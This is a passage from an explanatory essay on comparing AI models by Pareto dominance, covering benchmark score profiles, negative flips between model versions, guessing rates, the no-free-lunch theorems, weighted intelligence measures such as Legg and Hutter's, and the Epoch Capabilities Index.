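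Gemini still nearly dominates Claude when the overall score is split into its parts, leading on 59 of 60 measures (ten for each language). The exception is choosing the right logging tool in Python, where Claude scores 0.950 and Gemini 0.945. Qwen3 Coder beats Gemini by a wider margin at choosing the tool in JavaScript, with 100% to Gemini's 97.8%. But this measure covers only statements that a model had put in the right place, which Qwen did in 103 cases and Gemini in 177. The two models were therefore not compared on the same questions, as they should be in a score profile. If Qwen's 103 were mostly the easy ones, its perfect score is little evidence of which model chooses tools better.

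The ranking also depended on how the researchers built the test. They assembled a second set of 744 cases from the history of real projects, in which a developer had added a logging statement to existing code. Scores were lower on this set, and Gemini and Claude no longer held the top two places in every language.

Changing the human language can also change how models rank. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) tested six models as judges, which marked coding agents' work from 0 to 100. The judges marked the same 55 tasks in eight languages, using three evaluation programs, for a total of 7,920 runs. In seven of the 15 pairs of judges, one judge gave significantly higher marks in one language and the other did in another language. In the largest reversal, GPT-4o's marks were 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11.3 points lower in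 Spanish.

Mahmood and colleagues used an intersection-union test for reversals, which required one judge to lead significantly in one language and the other judge to lead significantly in a second. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the 15 pairs of judges. However, for each pair they chose the two languages with the strongest reversal out of 28 possible combinations, and the correction does not account for that choice. The reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 has an adjusted p-value of about one in ten million, so it would easily remain significant under a stricter correction. Others have adjusted p-values of 0.002 to 0.003 and might not.

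These results also reflect how generously each model marks more than how well it judges. A developer whose agent gets a higher mark from one judge than from another could see the opposite after translating the test. The reversals do not show that GPT-4o judges better in English and worse in Spanish, because a judge that gives higher marks is not necessarily a better one.

### Answers that an update breaks

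Researchers call it a *negative flip* when an old model answers a question correctly and its successor gets it wrong. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, some negative flips happen by chance. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, the most careful measurement on commercial models so far, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the change was statistically significant after correction and the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points. As a check, they shuffled the answers between the two versions 1,000 times for each comparison, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable change.

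| Update | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH, hard part | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
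| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH, hard part | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench (following instructions) | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.5 has a higher average than GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks, so it dominates GPT-5.4 if each benchmark counts as one task. It no longer does if the knowledge benchmark is split into its 13 subjects, because it scores 3.2 points lower in medicine (and 27.5 points lower in military science, though on only four questions). It also doesn't dominate if each question counts as a task, since it did reliably worse on 56 of the 900 questions and even one would have ruled out dominance.

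The update to GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much the scoring rule matters. On IFBench, Sol scores 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under the strict rule but only 0.04 points below under the loose rule, which overlooks small differences in format. The update might cause problems for a company whose software reads the model's output, but a person reading the same answers would hardly notice the change.

Running each question once would not have reliably identified individual changes. When Xu and Wu drew one run at random for each question and model, 175 answers went from right to wrong across all their comparisons. Only 87 of these were on questions where the newer model had become reliably worse, and eight were on questions where it had become reliably better. The rates of change they report probably overstate how much changes in ordinary use, because they deliberately chose benchmarks with many questions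 that the models sometimes get right and sometimes wrong, and rejected several popular tests on which the models' answers were too consistent.

Comparing two models in both directions shows whether the new one is an improvement that breaks a few things or just gets different things right. Yu and colleagues had models grade search results. With one of their prompts, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of Llama 3's correct judgements wrong, while Llama 3 got 21.8% of Llama 3.1's correct judgements wrong. The newer version was clearly stronger overall, but not at least as good on every judgement.

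Nobody has found a dependable way to predict which correct answers an update will turn into wrong ones, known as negative flips. Sheng and Lu tested warning signs on pairs of small open models, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The old model's uncertainty about a question explained only part of the negative flips, and less of them on harder tasks. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and easy mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same answer helped more often. Combining several measures rarely beat the best single one.

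### Higher scores and more guessing

One of the clearest trade-offs among current models is between general ability and guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions and lets them decline to answer. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and declined answers.

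| System | Place on the Intelligence Index | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | second, above Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 points | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 points | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | below Gemini 4 Carbon | 4% |

Artificial Analysis reported the index places in mid-November, except Argon's, which is from October, when Carbon took first place. The rates are from October and November, with Astra and Opus at maximum effort and the two Gemini models at high effort. Carbon dominates Opus 5.5 on these two criteria, scoring slightly higher on the index and guessing much less. No other model in the table dominates Carbon, because Astra scores higher on the index but guesses more, and Argon guesses less but scores lower.

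The guessing rate depends on how many questions a model gets right, because it leaves those questions out. Combining it with the benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, gives both percentages. Carbon's net score of 54 implies about 59% right and 5% wrong, while Opus 5.5's net score of 48 implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus therefore gets more questions right but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. If the number of right answers is a separate criterion, Carbon no longer dominates Opus.

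The Intelligence Index already rewards models for not guessing, but gives this a small weight. According to Raschka, not guessing makes up 5% of the index, and accuracy on the same questions makes up 10%. Astra's score for not guessing is 48 points below Carbon's, which lowers its index score by only about 2.4 points. A buyer for whom a confident wrong answer is expensive, such as a law firm, could reasonably give not guessing far more weight.

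### New models that dominate old ones

Clear cases of dominance exist, mostly when models are compared on only a few criteria. *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025) compared 71 language models on their size and their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Only 12 were on the Pareto frontier, so for anyone who cared only about size and loss, each of the other 59 was a worse choice than some other model. If size and loss were unrelated, the expected number on the frontier would be about five. Larger models tend to predict better, and this trade-off between size and loss keeps more models on the frontier.

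Price and performance often improve together from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher on the Intelligence Index than GPT-6 Astra. The new version costs 20% less per token (a unit of text) and, according to OpenAI, uses fewer output tokens, so it dominates the old one on all three criteria. Artificial Analysis also reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task, so it dominates Carbon on those two criteria. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 lead the previous generation on a longer list of criteria.

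Other updates fall short of dominance because they are worse on one criterion. GPT-6 Astra gained six points on the Intelligence Index over GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that its price was two and a half times as high. GPT-6.2 Sol improved on the index at an unchanged price, but its coding score fell.

A model can also dominate one from a competitor. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost, and on the coding index at about 60%. Since dominance allows ties, Astra dominated Fable on scores and costs together. But in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra led overall on Epoch AI's composite scores, 166 to 164, while Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164. If the software engineering score is included as a criterion, the two models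 are incomparable.

Neither of the current leaders is ahead on every task, either. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Intelligence Index and on factual knowledge. Astra is ahead on a robotics test, 79 to 75, and on building interactive 3D scenes, where its rating from human graders is 1318 to Fable's 1271.

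## Why no system is better on all possible tasks

The comparisons so far used lists of tasks that somebody chose: 15 lines of a table, 341 theorems, 900 questions. On a list of every possible task, two systems that behave differently are almost always incomparable. The best-known results of this kind are the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert published the first of them, about programs that learn from examples, in 1996.

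### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, a program is given some items with their correct labels and then predicts the labels of other items. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oats. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. The program is given the correct label, tasty or not, for six kinds and has to predict the labels of the other two.

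A label of 1 means tasty and 0 means not tasty. The six known labels leave four possible labelings of the two unseen kinds. Suppose learner A guesses (0, 0), learner B guesses (1, 0), and each learner's score is the share of its guesses that are correct.

| Truth | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | ½ |
| (0, 1) | ½ | 0 |
| (1, 0) | ½ | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | ½ |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

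A scores higher if one of the first two truths holds, and B scores higher if one of the last two does. Both learners get the scores 1, ½, ½ and 0 in some order, so the test for stochastic dominance, which compares sorted scores, doesn't separate them either.

How the learners arrived at their guesses makes no difference. Whatever the six known bowls were like, each of the two unseen kinds is tasty in half of the remaining possible truths, so either guess about it is right half the time. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple general version. If there are finitely many items and c possible labels, and every way of labelling the items is equally likely, then any learner's expected error on the unseen items is (c − 1)/c. That is 50% with two labels and 90% with the ten digits of a handwriting test.

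The theorem assumes that every possible truth gets equal weight in the average and that only errors outside the training set count, so a learner gets no credit for remembering what it has seen. If errors on the training set also counted, a learner that repeats the known labels correctly would dominate one that makes the same guesses about unseen items but gets the known labels wrong.

Equal totals rule out dominance, because a learner that dominated another would have a higher total. A more direct argument doesn't need averages. Suppose A and B disagree about even one unseen item. If the truth matches all of A's guesses, A gets a perfect score and B doesn't. The reverse happens if the truth matches all of B's guesses, so the two learners are incomparable.

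### Searching for the best option

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready proved a similar theorem for search. A search algorithm looks for a good option among finitely many, such as a short route through a list of cities. It checks one option at a time and can use the values it has already found to decide which option to check next.

Suppose three closed boxes each hold one coin or none, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes. Searcher A always opens boxes 1 and 2. Searcher B opens box 1, and then opens box 2 if it found a coin and box 3 if it didn't. Each searcher finds "coin, coin", "coin, empty", "empty, coin" and "empty, empty" in two arrangements each, so any score that depends only on what they find has the same average for both. But if the only coin is in box 2, only A finds it, and if it is in box 3, only B does.

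The theorem extends this to any finite set of options and values, any two algorithms and any number of steps. Averaged over all possible problems, an algorithm that searches for a peak by moving uphill does no better than one that moves downhill.

This theorem also assumes that the algorithms never check the same option twice and that the score depends only on the values they find, not on computing time. A searcher that breaks the first condition by checking box 1 again on its second turn finds a coin in four arrangements. Searcher A finds one in those four and in two more, so A dominates it.

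Two algorithms can have the same average score without winning equally often. One could beat the other by 30 points on one problem and lose by 10 on each of three others. Wolpert and Macready note that an algorithm might sometimes beat another by a wide margin but never lose to it by a wide margin, and that very little is known about when this happens.

### Every agent is Pareto optimal

The theory of reinforcement learning covers a much wider range of tasks than learning from examples and searching. In it, an agent acts step by step in an environment, which can be a game, an exam or a week of office work. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its policy is the rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far. The agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted so that the total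 stays finite.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent for this setting that no computer could run exactly. It considers every computable environment, meaning every one that a program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It then chooses the actions with the highest weighted average reward. Hutter proved that AIXI's policy is on the Pareto frontier, so no other policy dominates it.

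Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy, however bad, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so AIXI's Pareto optimality is not strong evidence that it is a good agent. For each policy, their proof constructs "buddy environments" that reward it and punish its rivals.

Suppose someone claims that policy Q dominates policy P.

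1. P and Q must differ somewhere. Suppose that they act alike for three steps, and that at step 4, after the same history, P goes left and Q goes right.
2. Now build an environment that replays the observations and rewards of those three steps, whatever the agent does. At step 4 it checks the action. An agent that goes left gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and any other agent gets 0 at every step.
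3. P and Q earn the same rewards for three steps, and after that P earns the maximum and Q earns nothing. If the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the steps from the fourth onwards have a combined weight of 1/8, so P's score is higher by 1/8.
4. The environment is computable, because a program only has to store three observations, three rewards and one action. It therefore belongs to the list. Q does worse than P in it, so Q does not dominate P.

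The same proof works for a policy that always presses the same button, or one that deliberately fails every exam. Every agent is therefore Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality can't be used to tell good agents from bad ones. Restricting the list to simple environments doesn't necessarily help, because the buddy environment is simple, with only finitely many internal states.

Language models choose their words partly at random, but a version of the argument still applies to them. Each system's probabilities over sequences of actions add up to one, so if systems A and B differ at all, B must be more likely than A to produce some sequence. An environment that rewards only that sequence favours B.

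### What follows for "A is more capable than B"

Applied to two AI systems, the argument has three premises:

1. "More capable" means that A dominates B.
2. The list of tasks includes every computable task.
3. A and B sometimes behave differently, at a point where it can still affect the score.

So A is not more capable than B, and by the same argument B is not more capable than A. The third premise is true of any two models that people would want to compare. (If two systems behave identically, they can differ only in things like cost, and then the cheaper one dominates.) Anyone who still calls A more capable has to reject one of the first two premises, either by using a weaker relation than dominance or by considering fewer tasks.

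Shortening the list of tasks seems reasonable, because the ones on which A loses can be very contrived, such as an exam whose answer key is whatever B would write. But some real jobs are a little like that exam, as when a company's software depends on the exact format of an old model's answers.

The argument doesn't show that A and B are equally capable, since incomparable systems are not equal. It also doesn't show that B wins on many tasks anyone cares about. Lattimore and Hutter note that people often cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that there can be no general-purpose algorithm. That conclusion needs a further premise, that the tasks where such an algorithm fails matter about as much as those where it succeeds.

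### Are all possible tasks equally likely?

Most critics of the theorems object to the uniform average. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if the sky has been blue for the last 1,000 years, a uniform average over possible sky colours makes green as likely as blue tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar criticism. Counting all truths equally amounts to assuming that the six known bowls of oats carry no information about the other two, so it is not surprising that no learner does better than guessing.

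Igel and Toussaint show that all search algorithms have the same plain average performance over a set of problems if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling the values among the options always gives another problem in the set. For example, the set of problems in which exactly one of three boxes holds a coin is closed under permutation, because moving the coin to another box gives another problem in the set. The set of maps of real landscapes is not, because shuffling the heights turns hills into random noise.

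Sets closed under permutation are rare. The eight arrangements of three boxes form 255 non-empty sets, and only 15 are closed, one for each non-empty choice of allowed coin totals. With four boxes, only 31 of 65,535 are closed. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed. On any set that isn't closed, some algorithm has a higher average than another, though the theorem doesn't identify which.

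Lattimore and Hutter propose an alternative to the uniform average, based on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. They give more weight to simpler labellings, meaning those that shorter programs can produce. With yes/no labels and a fixed number of unseen items, some learner then has an expected error below one half if there are enough items in total. Their proof uses a learner that predicts "yes" whenever every known label is "yes". This works because the rule "always yes" is so simple that it keeps a substantial weight however many items there are. The advantage may be tiny, and they call the result "extremely weak".

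A learner that adopts the simplest rule consistent with its examples does well on problems with a simple structure, but only if the examples are varied enough. Suppose the items are the 16 four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight strings, all of their labels are 0. The simplest rule is then probably "always 0", which is wrong for every remaining string. If the examples were chosen at random, the learner would very likely find the right rule. Preferring simple rules therefore doesn't produce a learner that succeeds everywhere. This learner also can't be run exactly on any computer.

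These are good objections to the claim that all systems are equal on average, but they don't affect the argument about dominance, which uses no weights. In the table of the two learners, changing the probabilities of the four truths changes both averages, but A still does worse than B if the truth is (1, 0). A dominates B only if the list of truths leaves out both (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example because someone knows that the first unseen kind of oats is not tasty. A does better than B on both of the remaining truths.

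Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker theorem that also needs no average. Every learner that uses only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well. But they argue that most standard methods use more than data, because the user also supplies a model, a set of hypotheses about how the labels might depend on the features. Such a method should then be judged by how well it does if the model is right. A Bayesian learner, for example, gradually shifts its confidence towards the hypotheses that predict the examples best. Under weak conditions, whichever hypothesis in the model is true, its error approaches the lowest possible for someone who already knew the truth. A method that shifted its confidence towards the hypotheses that predict worst would have no such guarantee.

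### Wolpert's later reading

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that the theorems should "in no sense" be interpreted as advocating a uniform distribution. He treats the uniform average as a tool for proving results about other distributions. An algorithm's expected performance is the average of its scores on all problems, weighted by each problem's probability. The scores describe only the algorithm and the probabilities describe only the world, so an algorithm does well if its high scores fall on the likely problems.

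Wolpert shows that any two algorithms perform equally well on average, whether one averages over all problems or over all possible ways of assigning probabilities to them. So knowing that some problems are more likely than others isn't enough to prefer one algorithm. A person also has to know something about which problems are likely, and the algorithm has to suit those problems.

This also applies to using benchmarks to predict performance on new tasks. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms, and Smith's have beaten Jones's on most problems so far. Averaged over all possible worlds, betting on Jones for the next problem does as well as betting on Smith, even if Jones's algorithm always searches at random. Most people would still bet on Smith, and Wolpert isn't recommending a bet on Jones. He observes that scientists all rely on past tests as a guide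 to future ones, and that nobody has precisely stated the assumption behind this.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that there is one general assumption to find. In their view, each use of a learning method depends on local assumptions about the problem, which people can examine and dispute one at a time. For a benchmark of software repairs, the local assumption might be that future repairs will resemble the ones in the test, which is much easier to check than a claim about all possible worlds.

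### Exceptions to the theorems

One system can still dominate another if the scoring rule doesn't penalize early mistakes. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) studies learners that predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. On his simplest criterion, a learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

For every learner A, there is a learner that dominates it. A is always wrong on the sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what A predicts. The new learner predicts this sequence for as long as the data match it, and switches to A's predictions after the first mismatch. It succeeds on this sequence, and also on every sequence on which A succeeds, because its mistakes before the switch don't count. The same method produces a third learner that dominates the second, and so on forever, so no learner is best. Every learner also has what Belot calls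 an "evil twin", a learner that succeeds only where the original fails, for example by always predicting the opposite digit.

If every wrong digit counted, the new learner would no longer dominate A, because it would make one more mistake than A on any sequence that begins with the digit A predicts.

Self-play is another exception. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready consider programs that play practice games to prepare a champion. The champion chooses a move, and the opponent makes the most damaging reply. The champion's score is therefore the worst payoff its move can have, even if the reply that causes it never came up in practice. The theorem for search doesn't cover this case because it applies only to scores that depend on the values already found.

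In the smallest example, the champion has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every combination has a payoff of ½ or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff tables. Suppose the champion has practised against the second reply to each move, and the payoff was ½ for move 1 and 1 for move 2. Move 1 can then guarantee only ½, while move 2 guarantees either ½ or 1, depending on the untried reply. Move 2 is at least as good in all four tables that fit these results, and better in two of them. Over all 16 tables, choosing the move with the better practice result dominates choosing the one with the worse result, if both rules break ties the same way. It guarantees a higher payoff in four tables and the same payoff in the other 12.

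Wolpert and Macready write that in self-play one algorithm can be superior "for all possible joint payoff functions", but their general proof establishes only that it has a higher average. The dominance in the small example disappears with as few as three possible payoffs. Suppose the payoffs are ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and that during practice, move 1 has yielded ⅔ and move 2 has yielded 1. Move 2 has the higher expected guarantee, ⅔ compared with 5/9 for move 1. But if the untried replies yield 1 for move 1 and ⅓ for move 2, move 1 guarantees ⅔ and move 2 only ⅓. In another of their examples, the algorithm with the higher average does at least as well as its rival on only about 62% to 74% of payoff functions.

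### Ranking agents by weighting environments

If no agent dominates another, weights can still rank them. Legg and Hutter proposed such a measure of intelligence in 2007. (A later section describes another approach, in which the environments vote.) In a simplified form, an agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, V(π, ν) is the score of policy π in environment ν, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. Every agent gets a number between 0 and 1, so the measure gives a total order. AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same weights as the measure.

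The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In this theory the language is a *reference machine*, a universal computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program of fixed length can translate from one machine to the other. This matters little in pure prediction, where changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. It matters much more in the measure of intelligence, because a ten-bit change in K multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024.

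Leike and Hutter show that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on how the environments are weighted. Suppose that in one environment, the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to a reward of 1 forever, and every other action leads to 0 forever. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight, an agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and any other agent scores below 0.001. So if A and B start with different actions, one choice of weights puts A near the top and B near the bottom, and another choice reverses them. Under suitable weights, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible intelligence score, while an AIXI built with other weights scores close to zero.

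AIXI's behavior also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter construct starting weights that make AIXI predict zero reward forever if it departs from a fixed routine. As long as the routine yields enough reward, AIXI never departs from it, and so never gets evidence that the prediction is false.

One remedy is to allow only natural reference machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to average over machines according to how easily they simulate one another, which fails because the required average doesn't exist. Another idea is to require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

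A claim that one system is better than another therefore needs to specify either a list of tasks or a set of weights. For example, the claim "Anthropic's new models beat the previous generation on all 15 lines of this table" specifies a list of tasks, and it is true. "The new models are better at everything" is false if "everything" includes every possible task, and it will remain false however much AI improves.

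## What a single capability score adds and hides

The usual way to rank every system on a chosen list of tasks is to give each task a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and compare the systems' weighted average scores. A system that dominates another always has the higher average, and the averages also rank pairs in which neither system dominates the other.

For those pairs, the order depends on the weights. In the first section's invented example, system A scored (90, 80, 70), B scored (85, 75, 70) and C scored (95, 60, 65). Equal weights put C last, but weights of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 put C first with an average of 90, ahead of A with 88 and B with 83.25. B ranks below A under any positive weights.

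### When every set of weights agrees

A dominates B exactly when A has the higher average under every set of positive weights.

One half of the proof shows that if A dominates B, A has the higher weighted average for any positive weights. A's lead is the sum of wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) over all tasks, where wᵢ is the weight of task i and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two systems' scores on it. If A dominates B, no term is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive.

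For the other half, suppose that A does not dominate B. If their profiles are identical, their averages tie. Otherwise B leads on some task by g points. On a scale from 0 to 100, A can lead by at most 100 points on any other task. If the task on which B leads has weight w, A's overall lead is at most 100(1 − w) − gw, which is negative when w is greater than 100/(100 + g). So some set of positive weights puts B ahead.

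C leads A by five points on task 1, and A's largest lead on another task is 20 points, so C always has the higher average if task 1 gets more than 80% of the weight. C can also have the higher average when task 1 gets less, because it does so exactly when the weight of task 1 exceeds one half plus 1.5 times the weight of task 2. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, C would have the higher average 10% of the time.

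Dominance is therefore the ranking you get without assuming anything about the weights. A buyer who assumes even a little about them can rank more pairs. For example, if no task deserves more than half of the weight, A beats C, although neither dominates the other. On the first three lines of Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 8.0 and 8.7 points on the two coding benchmarks and trails it by 2.5 on business workflows. Carbon has the higher weighted average only if business workflows get more than about 76 to 78% of the weight, depending on how the rest is split between the coding benchmarks. Many buyers who disagree about the exact weights would still choose Fable, at least for these three tasks.

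A weighted average can also hide a well-balanced system. Suppose three systems score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45) on two tasks. All three are on the Pareto frontier. The third averages 45 under any weights, while the better of the other two averages at least 50, so the third never ranks first. Someone whose work needs both skills at once, such as reading a chart and then writing code from it, might still prefer the balanced system.

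### Order and distance

Dominance depends only on which system scores higher on each test. An average also depends on the size of each difference, and it counts a ten-point gain the same wherever it occurs.

Suppose system X scores 98% and 50% on two tasks, and system Y scores 90% and 60%. Y has the higher average, 75 against 74. But on the first task X makes only a fifth as many errors as Y, and someone might reasonably call that the larger difference. One scale that reflects this is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On that scale X has 3.89 and 0, Y has 2.20 and 0.41, and X has the higher average. Both scales agree about who is ahead on each task, so the reversal comes entirely from the distances. (Voting rules, which use only the order, avoid this problem and have others.)

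A single score can also rank systems correctly without measuring the gaps between them. The first and second runners in a race may finish a second apart or an hour apart, and their places don't show which. Claiming that one model improved on its predecessor twice as much as another did requires a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

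The best-known attempt to build such a scale for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has a further advantage over an average, which is that it can compare two models that have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

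score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. For example, on an invented benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one with 150 should score 73% and one with 160 should score 88%.

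Nobody observes capability or difficulty directly. Ho and colleagues estimated both from a table of scores, as follows.

1. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the table. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.
2. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
3. A computer then adjusted all of these numbers together to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.
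4. They fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The scale depends on overlaps between benchmarks. If an old model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and a new model has taken the medium test and a hard one, the medium test connects the two models and also connects the easy test with the hard one. The method therefore ranks benchmarks by difficulty without relying on anyone's opinion.

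Scores near 0% or 100% are poor evidence of capability, because a small change in the score there implies a large change in capability. The fit therefore gives them little influence. In the invented example, a score of 50% implies a capability of 140, and a score one percentage point higher implies only 0.4 more. A drop from 99% to 98% lowers the implied capability by about seven.

Step 4 is necessary because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 15 °C is not 50% hotter than 10 °C.

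Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that each benchmark's curve is logistic. If someone stretched the top of the scale so that models above 150 were twice as far apart, and bent every benchmark's curve to match, the new version would predict exactly the same scores and rank the models in the same order. The only drawback would be that the curves were no longer logistic, a shape Ho and colleagues chose because it is simple and scores tend to follow it roughly. Equal steps on the index can also be unequal steps on another measure, such as the length of task that models can complete. When the index came out, five points corresponded to about a doubling of that length, measured by how long the task takes a person.

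If two models have been tested on the same benchmarks and one dominates the other, the least-squares fit also gives the dominant one a higher capability, because raising any score makes higher capabilities fit better relative to lower ones. If they have been tested on different benchmarks, the ranking depends on the statistical model being right and on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the models' answers are the same. New results for some models can also slightly shift the capability estimates of others.

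The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index now uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives each value a range of uncertainty.

### A prediction about every benchmark

Because every curve rises, this model implies that if two systems have different ratings, the higher-rated one uniformly dominates the other, with a higher expected score on every benchmark. This means no two systems are incomparable in expected scores. A weighted average doesn't imply this, so a rating from this model is a much stronger claim, and benchmark results can prove it wrong.

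One test of whether a single dimension is enough uses separate ratings for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how to estimate each rating from the benchmarks in its field. A mathematics rating of 160 means that the model does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general rating of 160. If one dimension were enough, a model's ratings in every field would equal its general rating apart from noise. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it in software engineering. Those gaps were only two or three points and could be noise, so patterns across many models are better evidence.

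Ho and colleagues looked for such patterns in the errors of their predictions. Their model predicts scores well on most benchmarks with enough data, accounting on average for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its rating implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. They say that a single number cannot fully describe what an AI system can do, and that they assumed it could to see how far the simplest version would go.

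In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for a second dimension in benchmark scores. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the one that accounts for most of what is left, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and the largest were similar, so it was close to an ordinary average.

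The second component had positive weights for tests of computer use and long tasks, and negative weights for video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's recognised it as a description of Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, so the statistical evidence is weak, but Burnham takes it seriously because it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

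Burnham describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds. A higher score is a good reason to expect better results on an untested task in the deep world, but in the contingent world it summarises the tasks developers have worked on and implies little about the rest. Burnham thinks the second component is slight evidence for the contingent world.

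### How much one factor explains

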